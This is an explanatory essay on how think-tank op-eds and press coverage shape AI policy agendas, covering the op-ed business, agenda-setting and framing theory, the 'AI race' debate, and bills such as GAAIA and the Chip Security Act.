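# Op-eds, press coverage and agenda-setting in AI policy

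## How expert opinion articles are published, and what agenda-setting means

An op-ed is a signed opinion article written for a newspaper or magazine by someone outside it. In an editorial, the publication's own editors give its view. Many op-eds on public policy come from think tanks, organisations that employ researchers to study policy and, often, to argue for changing it. Their researchers now write about artificial intelligence in national newspapers, in the magazine Foreign Affairs and on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They generally hope that legislators and officials will read the articles and act on them.

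Political scientists use the term "agenda-setting" to mean influence over which issues receive attention, as distinct from influence over what anyone decides about them. An article might help to set an agenda without changing a vote. It might also benefit its author a good deal while doing little for its issue. Telling these outcomes apart requires knowing how such articles get published and how many steps there are between publication and a law.

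### The op-ed page as a business

*A Profitable Public Sphere* (Socolow, 2010) traces the op-ed page of the New York Times, which other American papers soon copied, to a piece of public relations. In the summer of 1956 Ed Barrett, a former assistant secretary of state, ghostwrote a short article about Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal for a client, the Suez Canal Company. He sent it to John B. Oakes, a friend on the Times editorial board, who liked it but had nowhere to publish it. The rival New York Herald Tribune ran it under the name of the company's chairman. Oakes later regarded this episode as the origin of the Times page.

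Oakes argued for a page open to outsiders through most of the 1960s. The publisher, Arthur Ochs Sulzberger, agreed only in 1969, when new union contracts had forced the company to look for revenue and the paper's price was about to rise from ten cents to fifteen. Sulzberger thought the page would help keep readers. A quarter of it went to a premium advertisement, and Oakes was furious that companies like Mobil Oil could buy space on it. The page first appeared on September 21, 1970. In six months it made a net profit of $112,000 on revenue of $264,900, and more than nine-tenths of that revenue came from the advertisements. The paper paid authors little, at $125 to $150 per article. Within two years the Chicago Tribune and the Boston Globe had op-ed pages too.

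Herbert Mitgang, the page's deputy editor, had already tried out the form in an older column. Essays ran to about 700 words. Noam Chomsky gave up on one after a round of edits, remarking that 700 words were far harder to write than 7,000. Mitgang found that good articles with good bylines rarely arrived unasked, so he solicited them. After the page's first year or so, a colleague, David Schneiderman, complained that it ran too much poor work by famous people while excellent submissions sat for months. This complicates any attempt to measure what publication does for an author's standing, because standing can also help an author get published.

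The New York Times has since dropped the term "op-ed". In *Why The New York Times Is Retiring the Term "Op-Ed"*, Kathleen Kingsbury (2021), the paper's opinion editor, explained that a website has no page opposite the editorials, and that articles by outside authors would be called "guest essays". Most other people still call them op-eds.

### Pitching, placing and paying

An author usually begins with a pitch, a short message to an editor about what the argument is and why it should run now. The Washington Examiner's *Guidelines for submitting an op-ed* (2026) are typical and ask for about 600 words, a proposed headline, a disclosure of any conflicts of interest, a promise that nobody else has the piece, and a few sentences on the thesis and its relevance to current news.

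That last demand is old and nearly universal. Pace University (2025) tells its academics that Noel Rubinton, an op-ed editor at the Long Island paper Newsday, would rather have an adequate article on the right day than a perfect one three weeks late. *Writing for Newspaper Op-Ed Pages*, an older guide from the National Academies, also advises writers to track the news and respond quickly.

Publishing an op-ed while its subject is still in the news is hard, because papers want exclusive pieces and take time to answer. An author who has heard nothing from The New York Times after three business days may try elsewhere, according to the paper's *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*. The OpEd Project's *Submission Information*, a directory for would-be authors, gives five days for the Los Angeles Times and a week for the Washington Post. Trying all three in turn can take two weeks, by which time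 the event that made the article timely has probably left the front page. If The New York Times accepts the piece, the author must supply an annotated copy with a source for every factual claim, and staff check it before publication.

Organisations therefore employ people to place op-eds, which means getting them accepted by a chosen outlet. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) describe this work in Washington in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, which reports an experiment on whether op-eds persuade their readers. Think tanks, the White House and the leadership offices of Congress have dedicated staff who edit and place op-eds. Smaller groups hire public-relations firms. Some former opinion editors become ghostwriters for chief executives and politicians. The going rate was $5,000 to $25,000 per article, depending on the sophistication of the piece and the prestige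 of the outlet. This range is a rough guide based on informal inquiries by the three authors, though two of them worked at a think tank and were well placed to ask.

Their employer, the libertarian Cato Institute, published 944 op-eds in 2015, but only 73 of them ran in the ten top newspapers. For the same year, Coppock and colleagues found 116 op-eds in top publications listed on the Brookings Institution's website, while the American Enterprise Institute reported 3,385. Such a wide gap between large Washington think tanks suggests that they were counting different things.

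The Cato Institute reported over 760 op-eds across all subjects in 2025. That year its scholars also met with congressional offices more than 290 times and testified before Congress 14 times. If a member of Congress takes up one of Cato's ideas, the idea could have reached them in several ways, of which an op-ed is the most public.

### Where the articles appear

Outlets address different audiences. Foreign Affairs, which the Council on Foreign Relations publishes, is aimed at both professionals and a broad general audience. The magazine tells contributors that it has no fact-checkers and relies on them for accuracy. Its reputation among people in government attracts authors. A Council press release from about 2006, *Foreign Affairs Again Ranked Most Influential of All Media*, cited a commercial survey of American opinion leaders that ranked the magazine above every newspaper and broadcaster.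 The release also credited one article on Iraq with helping to drive changes in American policy, but it gave no evidence for that claim and was partly a pitch to advertisers.

Lawfare says its staff write first for policymakers and practitioners but try to stay readable for anyone else. Under its *Editorial Guidelines*, the site almost never runs op-eds, and authors should avoid sentences that begin "Congress must act to". It is still relevant here because researchers publish there for much the same reasons they write op-eds, and their legal analysis often includes a recommendation. War on the Rocks, a site for defence specialists, is comparable. Its editors warn in the *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting* that they turn down most of what they receive.

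National newspapers reach far more people who were not looking for the subject. Editors at The New York Times ask for essays that engage readers who disagree with the author, and they count influence on policymakers as one mark of a good essay. Regional papers are also attractive because a legislator's own voters read them. They are hard for a Washington researcher to get into, though a local co-author helps. According to The OpEd Project's list, the Seattle Times gives highest priority to local writers on local topics, and The State in South Carolina generally does not publish authors from elsewhere.

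An organisation that publishes its own policy newsletter has no outside editor who can reject or delay an issue, but the readers are mostly people who already care enough to subscribe. One example is AI Policy Weekly, which Jakub Kraus wrote at the Center for AI Policy, according to an author's note on Lawfare.

| Outlet | Main readers | Usual length | Editing | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Affairs | Foreign-policy professionals, general readers | Long essays in print, shorter ones online | Authors answer for the facts | Rolling pitches; six print issues a year |
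| Lawfare | Policymakers, practitioners, patient non-experts | 1,500–3,000 words | In-house editors; links to sources | New articles every weekday |
| National newspapers | General public, policymakers | About 600–1,200 words | Fact-checking at the Times | Reply in three days to a week |
| Regional newspapers | Residents of a city or state | Mostly 500–750 words | Preference for local authors and topics | Reply in five days to two weeks |
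| Policy newsletters | Subscribers who follow the field | Up to the author | No outside editor | Same day if need be |

### Agendas and frames

Suppose a country's waterworks let AI systems set the chlorine dose, and no law requires them to report when a system gets the dose wrong. A researcher at a think tank wants a law that would require them to report these errors within three days.

An issue is on the media agenda if the press covers it, on the public agenda if ordinary people name it as a concern, and on the policy agenda if legislators and officials take it up. Van Aelst points out in *Media, political agendas and public policy* that communication scholars mostly use "agenda-setting" for the effect of news coverage on what the public thinks important, while political scientists use it for the competition among issues for policymakers' limited attention. A parliament, a government and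 each party also have their own policy agendas, which scholars measure by what politicians say or do rather than by asking them.

Politicians can talk about an issue without acting on it. A member of parliament who gives a speech about chlorine puts the issue on the symbolic agenda, which consists of speeches, questions and posts. The issue reaches the substantive agenda when somebody introduces a bill, writes a rule or moves money. Van Aelst treats the two agendas as ends of a continuum, with the state budget at the far substantive end. Budgets change little from year to year, and hardly anyone has found that the media affect them.

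An article also has a frame, a way of presenting an issue that selects a problem, a cause and a remedy. In the researcher's frame, errors go unnoticed because nobody has to report them, and the remedy is a duty to report. A union of water engineers could blame the same errors on staff cuts and call for hiring. A security hawk might blame foreign software and ask for a ban on buying it. All three help to push AI in the water supply up the agenda, but if the union or the hawk succeeded, the researcher would still not get a duty to report. This is a weakness of agenda-setting as a measure of influence. Van Aelst notes, from earlier work on Congress, that policymakers often agree on what the problem is but far less on what to do about it.

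### From article to vote

Suppose a dosing error makes forty people ill in one town. The researcher has a draft ready and submits it that evening. The attempt may fail at this stage if one newspaper after another takes its full review time before rejecting the draft.

If an article is published, reporters may call its author and mention the missing duty to report in their news stories, or they may quote only the water company and the ministry. The press tends to report the range of views already found among officials, a habit that scholars call indexing. This works against an outside author whom no official yet agrees with.

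Next an opposition member puts a parliamentary question to the minister. (The nearest equivalent in the United States would be a question at a committee hearing.) Van Aelst offers several reasons why politicians respond to the press. They treat it as a stand-in for public opinion, look in it for signs of what other politicians are doing, and learn from it. The article's argument has to be good only if the member is learning from it. A member concerned with public opinion need not have read the article. The minister replies that the ministry is looking into the matter, and very often the issue gets no further than the symbolic agenda.

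A bill needs drafting, allies and time on the parliamentary calendar, and more publicity does not always help. Van Aelst cites interviews in which American policymakers said heavy coverage forced them to make decisions even if they were not ready, and a study of US lawmaking in which increased media attention sometimes slowed bills down. Coverage of a conflict probably causes delay by rousing the other side. *Media and Policy Making in the Digital Age*, a review of this research, treats the media as the main arena in which people fight over the scope of a policy conflict, meaning how many others join it. Waterworks and software firms that would have ignored a quiet technical amendment may well send lobbyists once newspapers cover it. The final bill may also contain the union's remedy instead of the researcher's.

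Last comes the vote, which depends on who has a majority and what else that majority wants.

Suppose, for illustration, that an article has a one in four chance of passing each of the four steps after publication (to news coverage, to a question, to a bill, to a law). One published article in 256 would then lead to a law, or between three and four from Cato's whole output of 2015. The steps are surely not independent, since an issue that a minister already cares about will pass through all of them easily. Even so, an organisation could publish hundreds of articles without visible effect and still be acting sensibly.

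It is harder to start from a law and work out whether an article helped cause it. Suppose the reporting law passes five months after the article came out. The forty poisonings also came before the law, and they could have led to the coverage, the question and the bill without any help from a think tank. Van Aelst warns that journalists and politicians often respond to the same outside events, which makes it look as if the politicians were following the press. The problem is worse for op-eds than for news in general, because editors pick op-eds for their closeness to an event. The ministry may even have drafted the law before the article appeared. A researcher who hears that officials are preparing a reporting rule has every reason to publish an article in favour of one the week before it is announced.

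## How articles about AI define the problem and the remedy

The White House released its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), on July 23, 2025. The press release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), gave the title as "Winning the AI Race" and promised more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. The plan opens by claiming that the United States is racing for global dominance, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. It frames the problem as the risk that a rival may win, and the cause as red tape that slows American companies. Its remedy is to cut the red tape, build data centres faster and sell American AI abroad.

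*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects examples of how people in Washington use the idea of an AI race with China. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation. The head of a trade association called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws important for the race. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere. When the debate is framed this way, anyone who proposes a safety rule first has to explain why it would not help China.

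### One race, opposite remedies

The idea of an AI race with China was already familiar in Washington by 2025. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, it took hold in 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon began using it in their lobbying. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators in 2018 that restrictions on technologies like facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the armed forces, cited China when they pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety. The site warned that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned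 China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and cited it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

The last two administrations both accepted that the United States is in an AI race with China, but they disagreed about whether to let China buy advanced chips. The Biden administration restricted China's access to them in October 2022. Under Trump, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and he preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips rather than that China learn to make its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, largely agrees with Sacks, while Anthropic, which develops AI models, wants tighter controls.

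Transformer's dates show that companies were using the idea years before either administration built a policy on it, though the officials might have feared China anyway. The article's author also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has funded two of the research organisations in the story.

### Three essays and a rebuttal

Foreign Affairs published three long essays that start from the AI race but define the problem differently. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025) with Tantum Collins, formerly of the National Security Council. Colin Kahl, who once ran policy at the Pentagon, wrote *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government. Four of these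 five people worked in the Biden administration, so the essays include no defence of the plan by someone who helped to make it. Arbel and Tokson, writing on Lawfare, reject the race altogether.

| Text | Problem | Cause | Remedy | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | A rival may win | Red tape | Deregulate, build, export | Federal agencies, companies |
| Buchanan and Collins | America's lead is about to erode | Companies have outgrown what they can do without the state | Public help with power, talent and security in return for co-operation | Officials, technology executives |
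| Kahl | Policy aims at a finish line that does not exist | Each country leads in different parts of AI | Prepare for a long contest and manage shared risks with China | Foreign-policy officials |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Strategies rest on hidden guesses about the future | People commit to one story about AI | Test every policy against eight possible worlds | National Security Council, intelligence agencies |
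| Arbel and Tokson | Racing makes AI less safe | A misleading metaphor | Weigh costs and benefits, as with other technologies | Policymakers, lawyers |

Buchanan and Collins also describe a race, but they give a different cause for the problem. They argue that American companies got ahead with little help from the state but now need things that only a government can supply or speed up, above all electricity. Anthropic has estimated that the country will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. (Buchanan advises Anthropic, as the essay discloses.) The government would also admit more foreign researchers and help companies keep Chinese spies away from their models. In return, the companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI, and would work more closely with the government on safety testing. The two concede that grand bargains "often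 work better as tag lines than as policy". Much of their proposal continues policies of the Biden administration, in which both served, so a Republican official could accept the diagnosis and still see the remedy as Biden's programme under a new name.

Kahl argues that models, computing power, technical standards and robots are separate competitions, and that a lead in one does not carry over to the next. American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about ten percent, yet China may do better at selling cheaper AI abroad and building it into factories. If nobody can win outright, talking to China about shared risks looks less like giving up. Kahl had already made most of this argument in 2025 in *The Real AI Race*, a Foreign Affairs essay written with Jim Mitre. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre summarised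 that essay as a claim that the two countries were in at least five races. Kahl's titles went from the real race to the myth of the race within a year, but the argument changed rather little.

Sullivan and Feldman break the dispute into three questions. Will progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can improve itself, or will it level off? Are breakthroughs easy to copy? Is China racing for the most advanced systems or waiting to imitate them? Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and a policy that makes sense in one world can do harm in another.

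People who disagree about export controls on chips may really disagree about how easy it is to copy a model. If superintelligence is coming, copying is hard and China is racing, the paper favors tightening the controls as far as they can be enforced. If copying is easy because China makes good chips of its own, the controls are useless. If it is easy because Chinese companies steal American models or train their own on the outputs of American ones, the controls still slow China down. If AI levels off, copying is easy and China is racing, the controls might even hinder the spread of American systems abroad.

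Officials are supposed to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how the policy would do in the worst of the others. Sullivan and Feldman attach no probabilities to these worlds, so an official who already wants tight controls can choose the one that justifies them. There is some evidence on whether China is racing. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work) and concentrates on getting AI into industry. Several Chinese chief executives do say they want to build general intelligence, but they have far less money than their American rivals. Sullivan and Feldman leave open whether China is racing, but they describe a race to spread American systems even in a world where AI levels off and China is not racing.

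Arbel and Tokson object that a race needs a finish line, as the moon landing was for the space race, and that AI has none. They also argue that knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. A leader who speeds up may therefore speed up the others too. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and on know-how that is hard to write down.

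Much of the argument about an AI race depends on whether AI systems will improve themselves, since compounding gains could make a lead of a few months permanent. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, but people who fear losing the race dispute that forecast. Arbel and Tokson also argue, independently of the forecast, that winning such a race would mean deploying a superintelligent system before anyone knows how to control it reliably.

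### The race in local papers

On September 10, 2026, the Bangor Daily News, a newspaper in Maine, published *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026). According to its one-sentence summary, "every political and corporate leader" should take in the truth and significance of this claim. In the Action Plan, the danger is that China finishes the race first, whereas in this headline it is that anybody finishes. Ten days later, Newsday columnist Michael Dobie asked *What if winning the AI race means game over?* (2026). In October, a Nevada site ran Santomauro's *A Reckless Race to Superintelligence Is a Race Everyone Loses* (2026), which opens with lessons from the submarine force.

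A Maine senator's aide would learn from such headlines that an editor at home thought readers would care about superintelligence, and would get a line for a speech. A Foreign Affairs essay gives the same aide more, such as a question for a hearing witness about which of the eight worlds the administration thinks it is in. Neither the headlines nor the essay contains wording that an aide could put in a bill.

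### Articles about the wording of a law

Other Lawfare articles start from a legal text. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) goes through the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (GAAIA). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the bill as a discussion draft, for comment before it is introduced. Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that the draft ran to 269 pages. It would require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits. In exchange, it would preempt, or override, state laws on AI development for three years.

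The override applies to state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock found no existing preemption law that uses this phrase, so he compared it with phrases that courts know. It is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law that refers to AI, but broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal law on spam email, which covers only laws that openly name the forbidden subject. Courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did when it held that federal law overrode a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. The override might then also apply to a state law about chatbots for children, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

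Staff members can use this almost at once. An aide to a Texas representative learns that GAAIA would almost certainly override TRAIGA, the state's AI law. Someone working on the draft learns that its whistleblower section protects only employees who report a violation of federal law, and that a company might not have to act on a bad audit. According to Bullock, Trahan's office had signalled that it might fix both problems. It is unclear whether the article influenced this, since the sponsors had invited comments from everyone. They had opened an email inbox for them, according to *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also criticizes GAAIA for having no clause on what happens if a court strikes down part of it. Courts normally let the rest stand, so if companies defeated the transparency rules in court, the override of state law could survive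 without them.

People who have read the preemption clause closely also disagree about its scope. Bullock calls it sweeping, while *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* calls it extremely narrow. The sponsors could settle this dispute with a clarifying amendment, as Bullock suggests, but not the dispute over whether the United States is in a race with China.

*The Case Against the Proposed Chip Security Act in Taiwan* (Yih 2026), published in Lawfare, is about a plan by Taiwan's main opposition party, not the American bill of the same name. The party had not announced a text, but lawmakers had suggested that the legislature should have the power to approve some foreign investments by Taiwanese chip companies. Yih argues that Taiwan's constitution leaves decisions on individual cases to the executive, and that legislators could instead write the criteria for review, demand reports and use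 the budget. Legislative aides in Taipei could use these suggestions before a bill is written.

### Signs that a frame has travelled

Repeated wording is the sign that is easiest to find, but also the easiest to misread. The word "race" is very common, and writers often took it from officials. Kahl's 2026 essay opens with the Action Plan, and the earlier essay with Mitre opens with remarks by Trump, Sacks and Vice President JD Vance. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act*, which supports the American bill, quotes a House committee's statement that China is "racing to dominate AI". The headlines from Maine, Long Island and Nevada appeared within six weeks of each other. Their writers may have copied one another or used a common source, but they may also have chosen "nobody wins" independently, since it is the obvious reply to talk of winning.

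A rare phrase would be better evidence. If a senator asked a witness about "asymmetric bipolarity", Kahl's term for a world in which each country leads in different parts of AI, the question would be traceable to one essay. Nobody appears to have documented such a case for any of the articles in the table.

A remedy in a bill is a stronger sign of influence than a word in a speech, because someone had to decide to put it there. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) is a possible example. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on May 8 to make exporters equip advanced chips with a way for officials to check where they are. In July, the Action Plan recommended exploring the same thing.

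Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains a method for verifying a chip's location that researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, have studied. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which returns cryptographic proof of its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay gives a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

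The remedy weakened on its way through Congress. The original bill gave the government 180 days to require a mechanism. By March 2026 a House committee had extended this to a year and allowed several alternatives to the signal, including periodic visits by inspectors, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blogger's reading of the committee's text. The chip industry's association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3, 2026 to attach three chip bills to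 the annual defence bill, and that his was the last approval they needed.

The Chip Security Act, which may soon become law, includes a remedy that a think tank has studied. The sponsors may have got the idea elsewhere, though, and press reports of smuggling gave them a reason to act. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) mentions that several news organisations had documented smuggled chips reaching China. The opinion article in the Washington Examiner came out after the House committee had passed the bill. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, a think tank's case for the bill, also came out after the bill was introduced, so it could not have been the source of the idea. It did give supporters the useful fact that a single American export-control officer covers all of Southeast Asia.

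Copied wording is stronger evidence that a text influenced a bill than similar ideas are. Bullock found that parts of GAAIA's transparency section repeat SB 53, a California law, almost word for word. Unlike a statute, most articles contain nothing that a drafter could copy in this way. One exception is *Be It Enacted*, which was published with ready-made legislative text, but there seems to be no documented case of a bill that copied it.

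A frame might also move an issue to a different committee or agency. AI policy moved towards the security agencies in 2026. The White House put the National Security Agency in charge of a voluntary programme to test what new models can do in cyberattacks. In June the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its model Fable 5. GAAIA would take the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, out of the government's standards institute and give it some regulatory powers. Bullock traces the change in mood to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities became known in April 2026. Political scientists call such an incident a focusing event, because it draws the attention of the press and politicians at the same time. The shift would also suit an author who had spent years describing AI as a matter of national security, but crediting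 an essay with it would require evidence such as a drafter who remembers reading the essay.

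## Three views of what publication achieves

Think tanks keep publishing articles about AI, although hardly anyone can point to a law that one of them caused. There are three common views of what publication achieves. Some scholars and campaigners think articles change decisions by moving an issue up the agenda and shaping how officials see it. Others think an article mainly helps its author, who becomes known to officials, funders and employers and may later influence them in private. Sceptics think articles mostly follow decisions and events that have other causes.

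### Articles change decisions

In 1972 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw argued that readers learn how important an issue is from how much information a news story gives and where the story is placed. They had asked voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the 1968 presidential campaign, and the issues voters named closely matched the previous month's coverage. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs counts more than 300 later studies that document the same influence. He also argues that the press affects which aspects of an issue people notice. Coverage might lead readers to think about AI, and it might also lead them to think of AI as a contest with China rather than a threat to jobs. McCombs regards this second influence as arguably the press's greatest power, because it sets the terms of the debate.

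Op-eds are more likely to have this kind of influence. A single op-ed adds almost nothing to the volume of AI news, but it can introduce an aspect of the subject that reporters had ignored.

Legislators don't necessarily work on the issues voters consider important. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones connected the press to policy in 1993 with a theory called punctuated equilibrium, in which policy changes slowly for long periods and then a lot in a short burst. Most of the time, a small group of specialists, officials and interested companies runs a policy area, and few other people pay attention. Someone who keeps losing inside that group has a reason to bring in outsiders, as the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider pointed out in 1960. To attract outsiders, that person has to describe the issue in a way that concerns them, and the press is a good place to do it. If other committees,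 courts or voters then take an interest, the group may lose control of the policy.

The standard example is nuclear power. According to *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013), Americans at first associated it with growth and prosperity, and insiders made the policy. Once people thought mainly of health risks and disasters, more congressional committees and the courts took up the issue, and new policies severely limited the industry. The fight over how people see an issue can take place in new media as well as old, according to *Media and Policy Making in the Digital Age*, so a newsletter or a post could serve the same purpose as an op-ed.

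An article can have these effects without persuading a legislator. Wolfe and colleagues doubt that the press has much effect on what members of Congress think about an issue, but they think it can change which issue, or which side of an issue, members attend to. They also expect this effect to reinforce itself, since coverage can prompt hearings, which then prompt more coverage. The first coverage might even come from a publication that few voters read. Wolfe and colleagues cite Nelson (1986), who credits medical journals, along with the popular press, with turning child abuse from a private family matter into a problem for government. Lawfare might play a similar role in AI law.

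Some people in AI governance, the field concerned with regulating and overseeing AI, believe it does far too little to promote its ideas. They argue that a useful engineering idea spreads by itself because engineers want it, whereas a rule that costs companies money needs people to press it on busy legislators. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a post on LessWrong, asks whether governance and outreach should get much more of the field's resources. A reader disputed the premise, estimating that about 15 percent of the site's posts already dealt with those subjects. The post also describes a campaigner who had no political network but reported a 33 percent "conversion rate" in persuading people to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. However, much of the outreach these writers want consists of meetings with legislators and their staff, which an op-ed could at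 best help to arrange.

### Articles build standing and access

John Kingdon interviewed Washington insiders for a study published in 1984, and they said newspapers had little influence on their priorities. The insiders already had more information than they could use, and proposals came mainly from specialists in each issue. Wolfe and colleagues object that many of these insiders were sources for newspaper stories, so they may not have noticed what the press contributed. But if Kingdon was right, the most useful thing an article can do is get its author accepted among the specialists.

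An official who needs advice on chip exports cannot read everyone who claims to understand the subject. A byline in Foreign Affairs is evidence that a demanding editor accepted the author's work, and it makes the choice of adviser easy to defend to a superior. Funders can also count op-eds in an annual report, while most private conversations are hidden from them. An article might therefore be worth writing even if it doesn't interest the public, as long as a few officials or funders remember the author's name.

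In *Think Tanks in America* (2012), the sociologist Thomas Medvetz describes think tanks as organisations that must look scholarly, politically useful, worth funding and quotable all at once. A well-placed op-ed helps with most of these. Donald Abelson, in *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, warns against treating visibility in the press as proof of influence on policy. Andrew Rich's *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004) suggests that officials come to trust experts less when think tanks promote themselves aggressively and have a known ideology.

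*How think tanks drive polarization and policy* (Grossmann, 2024) is an interview with the political scientist E. J. Fagan, who has studied four think tanks with close ties to the American parties. Their YouTube videos get about a thousand views, but Fagan considers the organisations enormously important. They see themselves as "surrogate staff" for policymakers, writing proposals, discussing them and supplying people for government jobs. Before the 1980 election, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, drew up a plan for every federal agency. Ronald Reagan gave the plan to his department heads, and he had hired many of its authors to run those departments.

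Fagan also describes how Democrats rescued their health-care law in 2010 after losing the sixtieth Senate vote they needed to overcome a filibuster. Researchers at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a progressive think tank, wrote a memo with 13 steps for finishing the law under budget rules that require only a simple majority. They gave it to someone in the White House, and Congress eventually used that procedure.

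These stories are good evidence that think tanks have influence in private, but weaker evidence that publishing gets them access to policymakers. The researchers behind the memo had recently come from the Congressional Budget Office and the Congressional Research Service, which advise Congress, so they hardly needed an op-ed to establish their credibility.

### Articles follow power and events

Sceptics start from indexing, the press's tendency to stay within the range of views found among officials. Bennett proposed in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990) that journalists look mainly to officials with power over the outcome. Bennett thought nobody needs to order this. Indexing gives journalists a quick rule for covering a story, and they can defend it as democratic because voters chose the government. Bennett once pointed out to Tom Brokaw, the NBC news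 anchor, that his network had almost stopped covering El Salvador after Congress reached a consensus on it. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had stopped talking about it.

Bennett tested the idea on nearly four years of articles in The New York Times about American funding for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Opposition on the opinion pages rose and fell with opposition in Congress (correlation 0.63 or 0.76, depending on the measure). When the House gave in to Reagan in 1986, opposition on those pages fell to the bottom of its earlier range, although polls had shown a stable majority against the policy. Three of the paper's regular columnists kept opposing the policy, so the drop came from editorials and invited articles. If this is typical, an editor is most likely to want an outsider's article on AI when officials have already begun to argue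 about the subject.

The test has a weakness because Bennett measured opposition in Congress by what the Times reported, so some of the match may come from the newspaper's own changing interest in the dispute. *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, a study of coverage of a crisis over Libya, found a more complicated pattern. Journalists seemed to look abroad for critics of the dominant policy, and they gave some American politicians too much space and others too little.

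Organised interests may do best when newspapers don't cover their issue. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The public usually takes little interest in these rules, so parties and legislatures mostly don't get involved, and managers' organisations have a lot of influence. One chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), reports that business power falls as the public's interest rises.

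In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper describes the tools of quiet politics. Companies have expertise that officials lack. They also appoint many members of the expert committees to which governments often leave details, and their leaders belong to the same networks as politicians. Powerful unions in Denmark have used similar methods, so a think tank with good access presumably could too. On this argument, the number of articles about an issue is a poor guide to who is shaping the law. For example, many more people have written about the race with China than about the words "specifically regulating" in GAAIA.

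Culpepper only partly agrees with the sceptics. He thinks that groups with less money can beat business by drawing press coverage to an issue, because governments respond to voters only when they believe voters are watching. This would be a good reason to write op-eds about a clause that companies hope nobody will notice. The strategy does not always work. When Swiss campaigners proposed an inheritance tax, business associations told the press that it would kill small firms, which helped to turn the public against it. Culpepper also warns that publicity offsets business's advantage only if people get the same news, which they do less and less.

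Events limit authors too. Fagan says that almost everybody in politics is an "agenda taker" who has to work with whatever problem is already getting attention. Solutions go unused until a suitable problem comes along. Senator Carl Levin's office had been developing a reform of money-laundering law before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and after the attacks Congress put a reform of that kind into the Patriot Act. The think tank Heritage was founded because of a complaint about timing. According to its own history, its founders were angry that the rival American Enterprise Institute had published a book against subsidies for supersonic airliners about a week after Congress voted for the subsidies. The institute's president replied that he had not been trying to influence the vote.

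Publicity can also make opposition harder to overcome. If the losing side in a dispute gains by drawing in more people, the winning side should try to keep them out. According to *The Mass Media and the Policy Process*, which draws on Michelle Wolfe's research on Congress, coverage brings new participants and new definitions of the problem into the debate over a bill, which helps its opponents organise. But Wolfe found no direct effect on whether bills passed, so publicity may delay laws more often than it prevents them.

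### How far the views are compatible

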